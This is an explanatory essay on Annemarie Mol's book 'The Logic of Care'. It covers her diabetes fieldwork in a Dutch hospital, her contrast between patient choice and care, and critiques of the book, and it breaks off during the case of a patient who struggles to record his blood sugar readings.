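# The logic of care and the logic of choice: Annemarie Mol's study of diabetes care and its bearing on AI assistants

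## What did Annemarie Mol study, and what does she claim?

In *The Logic of Care* (2008), the Dutch philosopher and anthropologist Annemarie Mol studies people with diabetes in the Netherlands and the doctors and nurses who treat them. From this study, she draws a contrast between two ways of organising medical care. In the logic of choice, professionals supply facts and options and the patient decides, whereas in the logic of care, patients, professionals and devices keep adjusting treatment and daily life to each other. She concludes that more patient choice will not bring the improvements people hope for, and that health care would do better to improve by its own standards.

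The book came out in Dutch in 2006, as a contribution to a public debate in the Netherlands, and in a revised English version in 2008. In 2010 Mol was shortlisted for the British Sociological Association's book prize in the sociology of health and illness.

### Patient autonomy and care ethics

Until well into the twentieth century, Western doctors mostly chose treatments themselves and told patients as much as they thought useful. After the Second World War, lawyers and philosophers criticized this as paternalism, which means overriding or steering people's decisions for their own good. They replaced it with informed consent, which requires a doctor to explain a treatment, its risks and its alternatives, and to get the patient's agreement before starting. The rule is based on the ideal of autonomy, a person's right to run their own life. The Netherlands made informed consent law in 1995,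 with an act that treats doctor and patient as parties to a contract. According to Mol, medical ethics started partly from a fascination with the powerful doctor who decides over life and death, and its writers only gradually came to see the patient as the person whose decision counts.

Care ethics developed alongside this tradition and partly in opposition to it. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), the American psychologist Carol Gilligan argued that her field had mistaken one style of moral reasoning, which applies general principles of justice, for moral maturity. In her interviews she heard people, more often women, reason from their responsibilities to particular others. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto treated care as work that every society has to distribute, and tends to give to people with little power, rather than as a feminine gift. Mol, who calls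 Tronto's work groundbreaking, shares the care ethicists' view that nobody can defend good care as a general principle, as philosophers defend justice, because people shape and adapt it in everyday practice.

She departs from them by leaving gender aside and linking care less closely to kindness. She says kindness matters a great deal to daily life, but as long as "care" means tender love, people will contrast it with technology and see it as a friendly extra in an otherwise technical hospital. The care she describes includes needles, insulin and measuring devices.

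Mol practises what is now called empirical ethics, which looks for moral standards in what people already do in wards and clinics, rather than starting from principles and applying them. One of her cases comes from a Dutch nursing home where residents with dementia were refusing food. The doctors saw a symptom of the dementia. Various ethicists, writing in the newspapers, saw a wish to die that the residents could no longer put into words. The nurses and care assistants worked on making food attractive by mashing it or leaving it whole, feeding people with a spoon, or finding something that tasted of chocolate. Few of them gave reasons for what they did. Mol argues that these actions were themselves the moral work, and that an ethicist who listened only for arguments would have missed it.

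### The three stories of the prologue

Mol traces her doubts about choice to three events, which she says one could read equally well as personal experience or as fieldwork.

In the early 1980s Mol watched a discussion on Dutch television about in vitro fertilisation, then a new technique. She wondered whether anyone would mention the quantities of hormones, the months that women spend living by the calendar of ovulation and egg harvesting, or the fact that most of the couples would never have the child they hoped for. The gynaecologist on the programme quickly turned to a patient, who said that she badly wanted a child and that the treatment was her own choice. He then asked who would be so paternalistic as to deny it to her, and the discussion ended there. Mol noticed that his vocabulary came from the Dutch abortion debate of a decade before, where "her own choice" had been the language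 of women's emancipation. Here the same words made every question about whether the treatment was good or bad a private matter for one woman.

About ten years later Mol chaired a meeting between ethicists and psychiatrists. One ethicist described a patient on an open psychiatric ward who does not want to get up one morning, and asked whether the staff should let him stay in bed. Most of the ethicists readily said yes, on the principle that people may do as they like so long as they do not harm others. One of them worried that the man might be too ill to choose. One psychiatrist pointed out that people on a ward live together and have to keep shared routines, much as a family does at breakfast. Another said that patients often have to learn to make choices as part of their treatment, so the right response would depend on how far the treatment had come. Then a retired professor of psychotherapy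 said that it was all a question of money. On a ward with enough staff, he would send a nurse to sit by the bed and ask the man why he did not want to get up. Perhaps his wife was not coming that afternoon, or he was afraid that he would never be released. The professor thought that offering him the choice of staying in bed neglected him as much as forcing him out of it would.

The last story is about Mol herself. In the early 1990s she was pregnant at 36, and a national committee had advised women over 35 to have an amniocentesis, a test for Down's syndrome in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a long needle. The test causes a small percentage of women to miscarry. Mol had hers at the hospital where she was also doing fieldwork for another book. As the nurse prepared the needle, Mol said she hoped it would all go well. The nurse snapped, "Well, it is your own choice." Resting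 at home afterward, Mol wrote down what the nurse might have said instead. The nurse could have shared her hope, asked whether she was worried, or suggested a quiet afternoon.

The psychotherapist's remark gave Mol the frame for her book. The ethicists had considered only two alternatives, letting the man choose or choosing for him, so their only question was who should decide. Mol places both alternatives inside the logic of choice and contrasts care with neglect. A ward can neglect a man by the very act of respecting his choice, and people who discuss only choice and force will miss this. When the Dutch organisation for health research later offered grants for studies that would increase the possibilities for patient choice, Mol applied and was funded. Her proposal accepted that choice is more often than not a great good compared with force. She wanted to compare it with care, and to find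 out whether care is merely a soft kind of force. She concludes that care is something else altogether, though some readers have suspected ever since that it is a kinder form of paternalism.

Her interviews gave the contrast some support. Patients who complained about health care sometimes said that nobody had given them a choice, but Mol reports that they more often talked about neglect, though she gives no count of either kind of complaint. One patient, Mr Gradus, described the day his insulin pump stopped working, shortly after he had moved house. His new doctor did not know the pump. When he phoned his old hospital, staff passed him from one person to the next, and when he finally reached the manufacturer, he learned that the model was out of date and that there were no spare parts. He had no syringe in the house and did not know whether it was safer to eat or to wait. Years later he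 still spoke of how abandoned he had felt.

### Diabetes

Diabetes disrupts the body's regulation of sugar. Cells burn sugar, and they need the hormone insulin to take it up from the blood. In type 1 diabetes the pancreas produces no insulin, and people die quickly unless they inject it. In type 2 the cells respond poorly to insulin, and sometimes the body also makes too little of it. Diet, exercise and tablets may be enough to treat type 2 for a time. Type 2 accounts for roughly nine in ten cases worldwide, but most of the patients in Mol's book have type 1, because general practitioners usually treat type 2 in the Netherlands.

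Clinicians in Europe mostly measure blood sugar in millimoles per litre (mmol/l). One mmol/l is about 18 milligrams per decilitre, the unit Americans use. In people without diabetes, according to a Dutch textbook that Mol quotes, the level moves between 3 and 8 depending on how long ago they ate. People with type 1 diabetes have to regulate the level themselves by balancing injections, food and exercise. Too much insulin, a late meal or a long walk can bring on hypoglycaemia, blood sugar that is too low. At around 3.5 people begin to feel dizzy and irritable, and some become aggressive or talk nonsense. If the level drops further they slide into a coma, and somebody else has to inject glucagon, a hormone that releases the body's own stores of sugar. High blood sugar does its harm more slowly. A person may feel fine at 12 or 15, but over the years high levels damage the eyes, arteries and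 nerves, and can lead to blindness or the loss of a leg.

Most of the difficulty of living with diabetes comes from the difference in timing between the harms of high and low blood sugar. Keeping blood sugar close to normal all day, which clinicians call tight regulation, lowers the risk of complications years later but raises the risk of hypoglycaemia the same day. Patients and doctors therefore agree on a target value to try to stay below, which was 10 mmol/l for many people in the clinic Mol studied.

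Tight regulation became feasible only with home monitors and fast-acting insulin. Before that, people went to a laboratory every few months for a single measurement before breakfast, and the doctor might then change the dose. With a monitor, a person pricks the side of a fingertip, puts a drop of blood on a test strip and reads the number from a small device, several times a day if necessary. Laboratories also measure HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin (the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen) that has sugar attached to it. Red cells live for about three months, so HbA1c reflects the average blood sugar over that period. A person who swings between very high and very low can therefore have the same HbA1c as someone whose blood sugar is steady. Many people with type 1 diabetes now wear a sensor that takes a reading every few minutes, but these sensors were not yet part of ordinary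 care when Mol did her research.

Mol chose diabetes for several reasons. Diabetes care depends on industrial drugs and electronics, so nobody can treat it as a leftover from a gentler age. One of her informants remarked that since his diagnosis "the nineteenth century is no longer my favourite period." Treatment is also hard to separate from life for people who would die without it. And people with diabetes can make decisions as well as anyone else, so if choice suits their situation badly, the cause must be the situation. Mol also admits that diabetes was practical to study because, although there is much suffering in a diabetes clinic, it was seldom so acute that she felt in the way as an observer with nothing to offer.

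### Fieldwork in hospital Z

Mol sat in on the consultations of physicians and diabetes nurses in the outpatient clinic of a university hospital, which she calls hospital Z, in a medium-sized Dutch town. She read the books, journals and websites that professionals and patients read. She also interviewed both groups, and two others conducted and transcribed some of the interviews. Some of the patients lived in the same town, and others came from a small rural community in the middle of the country, where her research assistant knew people.

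The interviewers asked what had happened and what people had done, not what they thought. This extended the observation to places where a researcher could not follow, such as the workplace, the family table or a holiday. Ruud Stevens (the names are invented) recalled going to a friend's wedding soon after he left hospital. He was used to having bread in the evening, and the friend had promised to arrange it. A waiter came in with the plate and called out: "Where's the diabetes patient?" Ever since, Stevens has eaten what everyone else eats. His story explains a good deal about why a sensible diet fails, and asking him whether he valued freedom of choice would probably not have brought it up.

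Mol treats the people she interviewed as fellow researchers with knowledge to offer, but she says she does not aim to pass on their views and adds an interpretation of her own. So the reader never learns how many patients in hospital Z would have liked more say than they had. Mol also concedes in a note that the book does not differentiate much between patients by age, schooling or mother tongue.

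Mol compares herself to a chemist who distils a mixed liquid to separate its components. Real clinics contain good care together with neglect, mistakes and other ways of working, and she deliberately left those out to obtain good care in a pure form. She merges the clinic's many physicians into a single figure, "the doctor", who asks the right question at the right moment, though she knew that actual doctors often did not. When one physician in hospital Z sent all the clinic's patients a short questionnaire about their recent episodes of hypoglycaemia, the patients reported many more than the doctors had expected. The doctors had read the trials on tight regulation, but apparently they were not routinely asking their own patients how often tight regulation made them ill.

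Mol calls her book an intervention. In it she tries to put into words a standard that professionals and patients already half follow, so that they can hold on to it and use it to criticise bad care. She does not offer the book as evidence that Dutch diabetes clinics gave good care, and it cannot show this. Examples of bad clinics do not easily refute her, because she sets them aside in advance. The book also leaves open how often anybody meets the standard, which would take other kinds of research to find out.

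### "Logic", and care without cure

Mol took the word "logic" from philosophy and, as she puts it, "ran away with it". She uses it to mean the rationale built into a practice, not the rules of valid inference. This rationale covers what it makes sense to do in the practice and what would be out of place. It may be embedded in habits, buildings and machines rather than in anyone's thoughts, and the people involved may be unable to state it.

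The nurse's reply, "it is your own choice", is sensible if the amniocentesis is an option that a well-informed customer has selected, because it reminds the patient who is responsible. If nurse and patient are instead trying to get through a risky afternoon together, the reply is a blunder, and "Are you worried about it?" is the obvious thing to say. On Mol's approach, it matters little whether this nurse was an unkind person. The way the hospital and the law had organised the test made the first reply come more easily than the second.

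Mol's term "logic" is close to others in social science. Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian, wrote of discourses, in which words, materials and practices hang together at a given time and place. The sociologist John Law wrote of modes of ordering, several of which may be at work in one organisation. Mol borrows from both, but she is less interested in how such arrangements came about, or in whose power they serve, than in whether they make sense from within. She does not claim that they are fully coherent. Unexpected things happen in every practice, and a logic is only a tendency of events to fit together. Logics do nothing by themselves, since they are "not actors, but patterns".

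Writers on medicine often reserve "care" for washing, feeding and dressing wounds, and use "cure" for whatever acts on the disease. Mol calls all of it care, including technical treatments such as an insulin pump as well as gestures such as a hand on the shoulder. She points out that food and drugs may have similar effects on a body, and that a carefully dressed wound heals better. In a chronic disease, even the most technical treatment does not lead to recovery, but it makes life more bearable, which is what people say care does.

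Mol gives no stricter definition than that. Pichelstorfer (2012), in *Thematic Review of Annemarie Mol's The Logic of Care*, thinks the vagueness is deliberate and useful because it lets Mol find out what care is by watching people do it. But Pichelstorfer also thinks Mol and her co-workers use the word "practice" in several ways without examining it. She adds that close attention to uncertainty and constant adjustment shows little about how a way of caring becomes stable or spreads from one setting to another. This objection matters for anyone who hopes to apply Mol's findings outside the diabetes clinic.

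### What she claims, and how far the claim goes

Mol argues that the logic of care is "definitely better geared to living with a diseased and unpredictable ..." than the logic of choice, though she does not claim that it is better always and everywhere. She does not question choice in general, only the assumption that more choice is an improvement wherever it is introduced. People with diabetes make choices all day long, and she does not want to stop them. She treats choosing as one practical task among many, sometimes the right one and often a tiring one.

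Mol's doubt about patient choice does not depend on whether patients are capable of choosing. She describes two common objections about that ability, and the replies to them, without taking a side. The first is that illness takes away people's judgement, because they are in a coma, or feverish, or have just heard that they have cancer. Defenders of choice answer that most patients are in no such state, and that a frightened person may recover the ability quickly if the doctor takes time to talk. The second is that hardly anyone chooses well, sick or healthy. A 20 per cent chance of success sounds better than an 80 per cent chance of failure, though the odds are the same, and the freedom to swim every morning is worth little to a person who never learned to swim or cannot pay for the pool. The defenders answer that this is a reason to improve the conditions under which people choose.

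Mol asks how a person comes to face a set of options in the first place. Someone has to prepare a "situation of choice" by marking off the alternatives, declaring the facts settled and fixing the moment of decision. These arrangements imply a view of what a patient is, a customer in some versions and a citizen in others. If she is right, clearer leaflets and calmer consultations will not meet her objection, because they improve the choosing and leave the arrangement as it was. Since her objection is to the arrangement, it is much harder to test than the claim that people weigh risks badly, which psychologists can check by experiment. Comparing two purified patterns does not settle whether a whole way of organising care makes life with a disease better or worse.

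The most serious argument for patient choice is that it frees patients from a passive role in which they keep quiet while doctors examine and prescribe. Mol replies that patients in the clinic she studied were not passive. They injected, measured, counted carbohydrates and planned their exercise, and much of this work was tedious. For her, the useful question is therefore what patients have to do and whether it helps them.

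Mol's argument also extends beyond medicine. She says people in Western countries describe themselves as autonomous individuals and everyone else as embedded in communities and traditions. Post-colonial scholars have mostly criticized the description of everyone else, while Mol questions the one Westerners give of themselves. Westerners also depend on others from birth, she argues, and no longer grow their own food or bury their own dead. Their history contains a long tradition of care alongside the celebration of choice. In her view, reducing that history to a single ideal impoverishes it and makes neglect harder to see, because people who worry only about being controlled will not notice when someone is left without care.

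Mol is careful at the beginning of the book about how much of this holds outside hospital Z, and bolder at the end. In the first chapter she writes that the logic of care fits only the case she studied. A good case study supplies a point of comparison and suggests what to ask elsewhere, but does not predict what will happen there. In the last pages she recommends trying the logic of care on shortages of water, food and clean air, and in places where markets cause suffering. The two statements are compatible if one takes the recommendation as she phrases it, as something worth a try that will need adjusting in each new place. On that reading, the diabetes clinic supports the wider proposal only as a source of ideas. Two of the three stories that set her thinking, about fertility treatment and amniocentesis, concern interventions that a woman can decline without risking her life. An adult with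 type 1 diabetes may also refuse insulin, as Mol points out, but will die without it.

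## What does the logic of choice assume?

In the early 2000s, people who ran Dutch health care had begun to call patients customers, even those who need insulin to stay alive. The organisation that funded Mol's research held a conference called "Customers in Careland" and invited her to explain why patients might not benefit from being called customers. Her book treats the customer as one version of the person who chooses and the citizen, who has rights and signs contracts, as the other. She examines each in turn and then looks for what they have in common.

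### The customer

Mol acknowledges that the language of the market has attractions. A customer who pays does not have to feel grateful, is entitled to value for money, and can expect hospitals to offer what patients ask for. She asks only whether the people in a consulting room are buying and selling something, and leaves aside how a country should finance health care and what hospital managers might learn about appointments from banks and hotels.

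Mol's example is an advertisement from *Diabc*, a Dutch monthly magazine for people with diabetes. LifeScan, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, was selling a blood sugar monitor called the EuroFlash. The picture shows three young people walking in the mountains, with no sign of which one has diabetes. Above them is an enlarged monitor showing 5.6 mmol/l, which the magazine's readers would know is an excellent level. The picture shows no blood or test strips, although the company expected to earn its money from the strips, which cost about one euro each and fitted only that device.

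Mol does not think the real problem with markets in health care is that they leave patients alone with their decisions, as critics often complain. Someone choosing a blood sugar monitor from a magazine at home does lack the help of a diabetes nurse, who knows that older people struggle with small components and that young people want something they can carry. But patients can also test devices together and share what they learn, which she counts among the creative things that markets make possible. Companies can sell lessons and kindness along with the monitor. She suspects that if diabetes nurses had not existed, the monitor maker LifeScan and its competitors would have invented them.

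She objects instead to the boundary that every sale requires. A seller has to specify what the buyer will get, even if the package includes training and sympathy. The buyer accepts or refuses it, and the transaction ends. Care for a chronic disease continues until the patient dies, and nobody can list its contents beforehand because each step depends on how the last one turned out. Tasks also shift between professionals and patients. When people with diabetes began to measure their own blood sugar, they did more of the work and professionals did less, yet care improved because doctors could adjust doses more finely. So on Mol's account, care can improve while the supplier delivers less of it, which makes little sense for a product.

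When Mol asked for permission to reproduce the advertisement, Johnson & Johnson also sent a marketing manager, who wanted to learn from her criticism. Mol told her about an elderly couple who had given up holidays. The husband had diabetes and was used to dining at half past five, but the tour bus would reach the hotel at eight, and the next evening dinner would be at seven, with cake afterwards. Mol said the advertisement implied to such people that anything was possible with the right monitor, and that they had only themselves to blame if they stayed at home. The manager answered that the couple belonged to another target group, for whom the company had a simpler device and a plainer picture, of a man in a striped polo shirt. She produced a sheet that sorted patients into four groups by how much they knew and how much they wanted. The EuroFlash was for those who knew a lot and wanted a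 lot, "people like you and me".

Mol was ill that day and glad that her visitor had come to her, because she could not have travelled to the company's office, let alone climbed a mountain. She points out that clinicians also put people into categories, such as type 1 and type 2, but they do so by what people are likely to need, and then ask how this particular person is doing. The difference matters most for the group who know little and want little, who are a bad investment for a company. In hospital Z she heard about a patient whom the doctor and the nurse had stopped urging to look after himself, because it did no good. He still came for his check-ups, and they answered his questions. When he asked whether he should go to work with a slight temperature, the doctor told him not to take his temperature.

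She also compares how the two settings deal with what people want. Neo-classical economists treat demand as given, whereas advertisers try to create it. In the EuroFlash picture, the mountain walk stands for freedom. A diabetes nurse also favours walking, but she talks about carrying food, because working muscles burn sugar, and about good shoes and socks, because small wounds on the feet heal slowly in people with diabetes. She teaches a new patient, Mrs Jansen, to prick the side of her finger and never the top, because if Mrs Jansen goes blind in spite of all her measuring, she will need her fingertips to feel the world around her.

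No advertiser would mention that. Mol argues that nothing in a market prompts a seller to stop when further treatment is futile, whereas a good doctor will at some point say that nothing more can be done. But some doctors carry on with hopeless treatment, and some shopkeepers talk customers out of a purchase, so the contrast holds better as a claim about what care and the market encourage than about how doctors and sellers behave.

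### The citizen

Most Western countries now have patient laws like the Dutch one. These laws give both doctor and patient contractual duties, and the patient's is to be open about everything relevant to the disease. Mol compares the power that lawmakers wanted to take from doctors to that of feudal lords over serfs, and she does not want doctors to regain it. But she worries about the sort of person the law takes as its model, since "by definition, citizens are not troubled by their bodies". She supports this with three images of the citizen from the history of Western political thought.

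The first citizen controls his body. In the Greek city-state, free men governed in the assembly and fought in the army, and they trained their muscles to obey their will so that they would never be anyone's slave. Sugar burns in every cell of the body, and the will cannot direct it, although people also speak of "controlling" diabetes. A person with diabetes does better by paying attention and responding. The body of a person with diabetes also extends beyond the skin. In the 1950s, Dutch people with diabetes said that their pancreas was in Oss, the town where the Organon factory made their insulin.

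The second citizen, the civilised bourgeois, tames his body. Political philosophers held that people could rule themselves only if passion did not cloud their reason, and etiquette books likewise taught people to control burping and spitting. This discipline survives in the public meeting, where everyone sits still and nobody eats. Henriette Tilstra, who had just started a new job, told her doctor that she could handle the content of the meetings but feared a hypoglycaemia halfway through, when she might start to say strange things. Eating or leaving to measure her blood sugar would look odd. To be taken seriously, she had to give her body the attention that good manners forbade. She and her doctor discussed whether she should eat beforehand, slip out now and then, or tell her colleagues. When patients confess that they have "sinned", good doctors reject the word, because they don't treat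 pleasure as an offence. They object to a third beer because it raises the blood sugar and threatens later pleasures, and they will also discuss how to improve a patient's sex life.

The third citizen escapes from his body. He resembles a philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, who judges the world from a reflective distance, while natural scientists explain his body as a chain of causes. Nobody can keep that distance with a blood sugar as low as 2 mmol/l. Mol adds that patients often know things because of their bodies. When Tilstra feels dizzy and irritable, she suspects that her blood sugar is low, and people can train themselves to notice such signs.

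If these are the models, a patient can be a citizen only with the part of themselves that is healthy. Mol therefore proposes "patientism", by analogy with feminism. Women who demanded equality were allowed to become like men as far as practicable, which left men as the standard. Feminists then questioned the categories of "woman" and "man" themselves. Patientism would likewise take living with a disease as the standard, in place of normality. Mol dislikes the word and asks her readers for a better one. She gives no programme, but in Tilstra's case a patientist would presumably want to change the meetings.

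The weak point in Mol's argument is the step from the history of ideas to the law. Under a patient law, a person has to be able to understand and decide at the time, not to master their metabolism. Someone with diabetes can nearly always do this, including the day after a coma. Mol is more convincing when she says that bossy doctors are not the main limit on these patients. A doctor can prescribe insulin but cannot make anyone inject it at home, and most patients who say "I have no choice" about insulin are talking about the disease. Where doctors do have the power to compel, as with closed psychiatric wards or certificates of fitness to drive, that power usually comes from the law.

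### Facts, then a choice, then action

Mol describes customers and citizens as following the same sequence when they see a doctor, from neutral facts to a value-laden choice to technical action. The professional sets out what is known about the disease and the possible treatments. The patient weighs the options according to their own values and decides. The professional then carries out the decision, and everyone can evaluate the result. Mol thinks that most doctors, patients and managers would agree with this description.

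The sequence supports a good argument for patient choice. Doctors know more than patients about insulin, but they have no special knowledge of what makes a life worth living. Since the treatment interferes with the patient's life, the patient's values should determine which treatment is chosen. Anyone who accepts that facts and values can be separated in this way will find the conclusion hard to reject.

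The logic of choice also narrows the professional's job to giving information and carrying out the patient's choice. Patients often ask a doctor what she would do if it were her own father or child. Under this logic, answering may be kind but isn't part of her job. Patients have less power than it seems, because other people have already decided which questions to research and which devices to build, and patients choose from the results.

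Mol denies that the facts given at the start of a choice are neutral. Two publications from hospital Z use different blood sugar thresholds for hypoglycaemia. A textbook for doctors gives 3.5 mmol/l, where symptoms may start, which helps a doctor make sense of what patients tell her. A doctoral thesis gives 3.9, the level at which a healthy body starts to counteract the fall, because the thesis is about that reaction. Neither figure is a mistake, and the textbook's author helped to supervise the thesis. Each writer chose the threshold that suited the text's purpose, and so had judged what matters before any patient was asked to.

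A defender of patient choice can accept this. Doctors can say which definition they use and why, and the division of labour remains useful as long as doctors know more about the treatment and patients know more about what matters to them. Mol's point about time is harder to answer. The sequence needs a moment when the relevant facts are known and the options are fixed. That moment does not arrive in diabetes treatment, because patients and doctors learn what is possible, including what the target value should be, by trying. Mol accepts that other diseases are different. People with cancer may have to decide whether to put up with a treatment's side effects or to let go and die, and adjusting the treatment will not remove that choice.

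The sequence also affects who takes the blame. If everything was open until the patient chose, whatever follows looks like the patient's doing. Patients disappointed by an insulin pump are seen as having wanted it, and those with failing eyesight are assumed to have measured their blood sugar too little when they were younger. The nurse who told Mol that the amniocentesis was her own choice was reasoning this way. In the logic of care, people expect some things to go wrong because nobody controls all the variables, and they ask what to try next. Mol leaves guilt out for a practical reason. People who feel guilty think they deserve punishment, which makes it harder for them to look after themselves.

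But choosing something does not make a person responsible for every way it can fail. A customer who buys a faulty pump has a claim against the maker because there was a sale, and a patient whose doctor concealed a risk has a complaint because the law required consent. Mol sees a corresponding weakness in the logic of care. When people treat failure as an ordinary part of life, it becomes difficult to say when someone has gone too far and anger is justified. General rules at least give people something to appeal to when others treat them unfairly. She asks whether the logic of care has room for criticism, and does not answer. Mr Gradus, stranded with his broken pump, needed somebody to care about him that evening, but a rule that obliged manufacturers to keep spare parts would also have helped him.

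### Adding up individuals

In the logic of choice, people start out separate and form a group when somebody adds them together. Customers' demands add up to market demand, and citizens' votes add up to a majority. Public health officials often reason in the same way. Researchers measure the habits and bodies of many people and find which habits go with good health, and a campaign then asks each person to "choose a healthy lifestyle". Mol notices that the word "choice" changes meaning here. For patients, choice was an ideal that doctors still had to be persuaded to honour, whereas campaigners assume as a fact that people already choose how they live, and choose badly.

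Lies Henstra, one of Mol's informants, has type 2 diabetes and once lost forty kilos, but quickly put them back on. She comes from a family of food lovers and has loved food since childhood. Tjeerd van Eerden, a salesman, takes clients to restaurants and cannot skip a course. Being true to themselves would not help either of them, since Henstra, for one, truly is a food lover. They would have to become somewhat different people while still living among the same relatives and clients. People who manage this tend to have found a practical arrangement. Mrs Regters keeps full-cream butter for her own bread, but fries meat for herself and her husband in the fat that is better for his arteries, because one pan is easier than two. Mrs Zirsto was happy that her son's wedding had a buffet, because she could take what she needed unnoticed.

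Mol holds that campaigns which ask individuals to choose better are too general for many people's lives. A poster of someone running means little to a person in a wheelchair, or to someone whose blood sugar drops dangerously when they run. For years the Dutch authorities advised everyone to cut down on cholesterol, although, by her account, trials had shown no benefit for women before the menopause. The guideline writers discussed this but kept the message simple, partly because they assumed these women cooked for men who would benefit. Mol would rather governments changed the conditions people live in. Nineteenth-century cities became healthier because they built sewers and inspected food. The equivalent for type 2 diabetes might be free swimming lessons, separate cycle paths, and rules about sugar and fat in food.

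Her third reason is that a programme can do a population a lot of good while benefiting each person in it only modestly. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, 100 people die of a heart attack each year, and that the number would fall to 70 if everyone ran daily. For the population, that is a 30 per cent reduction in these deaths. For each runner, the chance of getting through the year without a fatal heart attack rises from 99 per cent to 99.3 per cent. About 333 people have to run every day for a year to prevent one death. Mol's figures are invented, and the one-year frame makes the benefit look smaller than it would to someone who kept running. If the same risks applied every year for thirty years, and nothing else killed anybody, the chance of dying of a heart attack would fall from about 26 per cent to 19 per cent. Many people would run for that, but the benefit to each person would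 still be modest compared with the benefit to the population.

Conversely, if a new treatment lengthened the lives of people with type 1 diabetes by six months on average, the gain would not show up in a Western country's mortality figures, because too few people have the disease.

Mol accepts grouping people when it helps to care for them. Type 2 diabetes is unusually common among the Inuit in Canada and among Hindu immigrants from Surinam in the Netherlands. The two groups may share genes that did no harm while food was scarce, habits of feasting formed in times of shortage, or a history of malnutrition in the womb and early infancy. Each explanation puts them in a different category and suggests a different kind of prevention. Researchers who studied early malnutrition compared recent Guatemalan migrants in Los Angeles with Dutch people born in the "starvation winter" of 1944–45. The two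 populations belonged together for this purpose, though a marketing department probably would not have grouped them.

Mol acknowledges that the logic of care can miss people who don't go to a doctor. Professionals wait in the consulting room for people to come, and surveys suggested that only about half of the Dutch people with type 2 diabetes had been diagnosed. Henstra thought that her sister might have it and that her husband might have high pressure in his eyes, but neither went to a doctor. "We are all brave," she said. A campaign addressed to everyone may at least reach people like her sister.

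### Are the customer and the citizen straw figures?

The geographer Nick Clarke admired the book, especially its account of care and its fieldwork. But in *The problem of choice in the logic of care*, a review for the journal *Area*, Clarke (2010) argued that Mol had set up the customer and the citizen as "straw figures to be easily blown over". A blood sugar monitor has a clear beginning and end, which makes it easy to argue that markets need such products, but patients may also choose between whole packages of care from different providers and consult surveys in which earlier patients rated their care. Clarke also objected that Mol compares care as people practise it with citizenship as philosophers have theorised it, and draws only on liberal theories. Communitarians, who stress that communities shape their members, and radical democrats, who stress taking part in political life, understand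 citizenship differently.

Mol anticipated some of this. She describes pure forms, and says in her notes that her market is a simplified one taken from neo-classical economics. She admits that a country can turn health care into a market, but argues that much would be lost. She also writes only about what happens inside the consulting room, while patients choose a provider before they get there. A patient who has picked the best-rated clinic still has to work out with its staff, week by week, how to live with diabetes.

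That reply only partly answers the objection. A patient who signs up with a clinic because it listens to people has bought something open-ended, so a market can work without a full list of what the product includes. The freedom to change providers also protects patients against neglect, the failing Mol cares about most, but she does not consider this benefit of choice.

Mol says in a note that her discussion of citizenship is about theories. For practice, she refers to a study of two psychiatric wards by her colleague Jeannette Pols. On one ward, the staff followed the letter of the patient law. They respected patients as free citizens up to a certain point, after which they could put them in seclusion once the forms were signed. On the other, the staff admitted to manipulating patients but never locked anyone up, because that would have spoiled the relationship. This is the kind of evidence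 Clarke asked for. It suggests that staff can respect a patient's freedom and still use abrupt force, though many people would call the second ward's methods paternalistic.

Mol is closer to Clarke's other traditions of citizenship than her chapter on the citizen suggests. Communitarians would agree with her that people belong to groups before they choose anything. Radical democrats might recognise her wish for patients to tell their stories in public, which she calls part of how people govern themselves and each other. Even patientism looks like a movement of citizens. Her argument is therefore an argument against one picture of the citizen, the self-contained person who decides alone. It does not show that patients have nothing to gain from citizenship in general.

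The method of contrast also treats the two sides unequally. Mol drew her account of care from a working clinic and removed its faults, while she drew her account of choice from an advertisement and a history of ideas. Pichelstorfer thought that the book shows impressively how the ideal of the patient who chooses can lead to poor care. The book does show this, but a claim that care suits people with a chronic disease better than choice also needs a comparison with choice at its best. Mol writes that only detailed studies of particular places can show what happens when the two logics mix, and she expects some mixtures to be better to live with than either pure form.

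## How does good care adjust as it goes?

When nobody can settle a treatment in advance, patients and professionals have to work it out while the patient is living with it. Mol calls this work doctoring, a word she wants to reclaim even though it can also mean tampering. She also calls it tinkering, which means trying something, watching what happens, adjusting it and trying again. Managers sometimes see only unruliness in it. Professionals often tell stories about particular patients that don't fit the sequence of facts, choice and action. Mol thinks these stories are a better guide to good practice than the sequence is, though professionals tend to treat them as lapses.

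### Mr Zomer's notebook

Mr Zomer has just learned that he has diabetes. The diagnosis is bad news for him, so the doctor who explains it has to do more than pass on information. She acknowledges that the news is bad, adds that there are good treatments, and tries to leave room for sadness without letting it take over. Like most people in his position, he presumably wants above all not to have the disease. Nobody can give him that, so the conversation has to start from what he needs to live with it.

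Over the next month Mr Zomer learns to inject insulin and changes his eating habits. The doctor then explains that, according to research, tight regulation of his blood sugar would lower his risk of complications, and says he might want to consider it. He would have to measure his own blood sugar and bring the results to the clinic, so that she could prescribe a more accurate and slightly higher dose. He could start with five readings on one working day a week. Mr Zomer thinks it over and agrees, because he wants to keep his eyesight and the effort seems worth it. Mol remarks that the logic of choice describes the scene well up to this point, since the doctor has supplied the facts and the patient has decided.

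He goes home to try it, and at the next visit there are hardly any numbers in his notebook.

Someone who thinks in terms of choice would conclude that Mr Zomer has changed his mind, perhaps because the measuring was such a nuisance, and that a respectful doctor should drop the subject. Someone who thinks in terms of care would guess that he meant what he said and then could not do it. His nearly empty notebook fits both explanations, but he has come back and would still like to try, which supports the second. Mol adds that people often find it hard to tell what they don't want from what they can't do, and that patients and professionals seldom spend much time separating the two. Instead, they talk about how to get the thing done.

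So the doctor begins by saying that it must have been disappointing for him. This is kind and also useful, because only he can tell her what happened at home, and a patient who expects a scolding has a reason to hide what went wrong or to fill in the notebook in the waiting room.

Next they look for the obstacle. The diabetes nurse watches Mr Zomer go through the procedure again, from pricking his finger to writing down the result. He may be struggling with the screw top on the container of test strips, or the display may be too small, or the device too bulky to carry around. If so, she can lend him another device. She also asks what he finds difficult, and it turns out to be measuring at work. He works on road construction and doesn't want to prick his finger in front of his colleagues. The only private place on the site is a mobile toilet, which is dirty and a long walk away, and if he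 went there several times a day people would accuse him of dodging work.

The nurse suggests that Mr Zomer take one reading on each of five days instead of five readings on one day, and she changes a page in his preprinted notebook so that the results stay easy to read. Other things could change too. Mr Zomer might take a course that teaches people to feel hypoglycaemia coming on, and a patient who was afraid of blood might have therapy. The doctor may also have to change. Mol imagines a communication expert who plays back a video of a consultation and tells the doctor to talk less.

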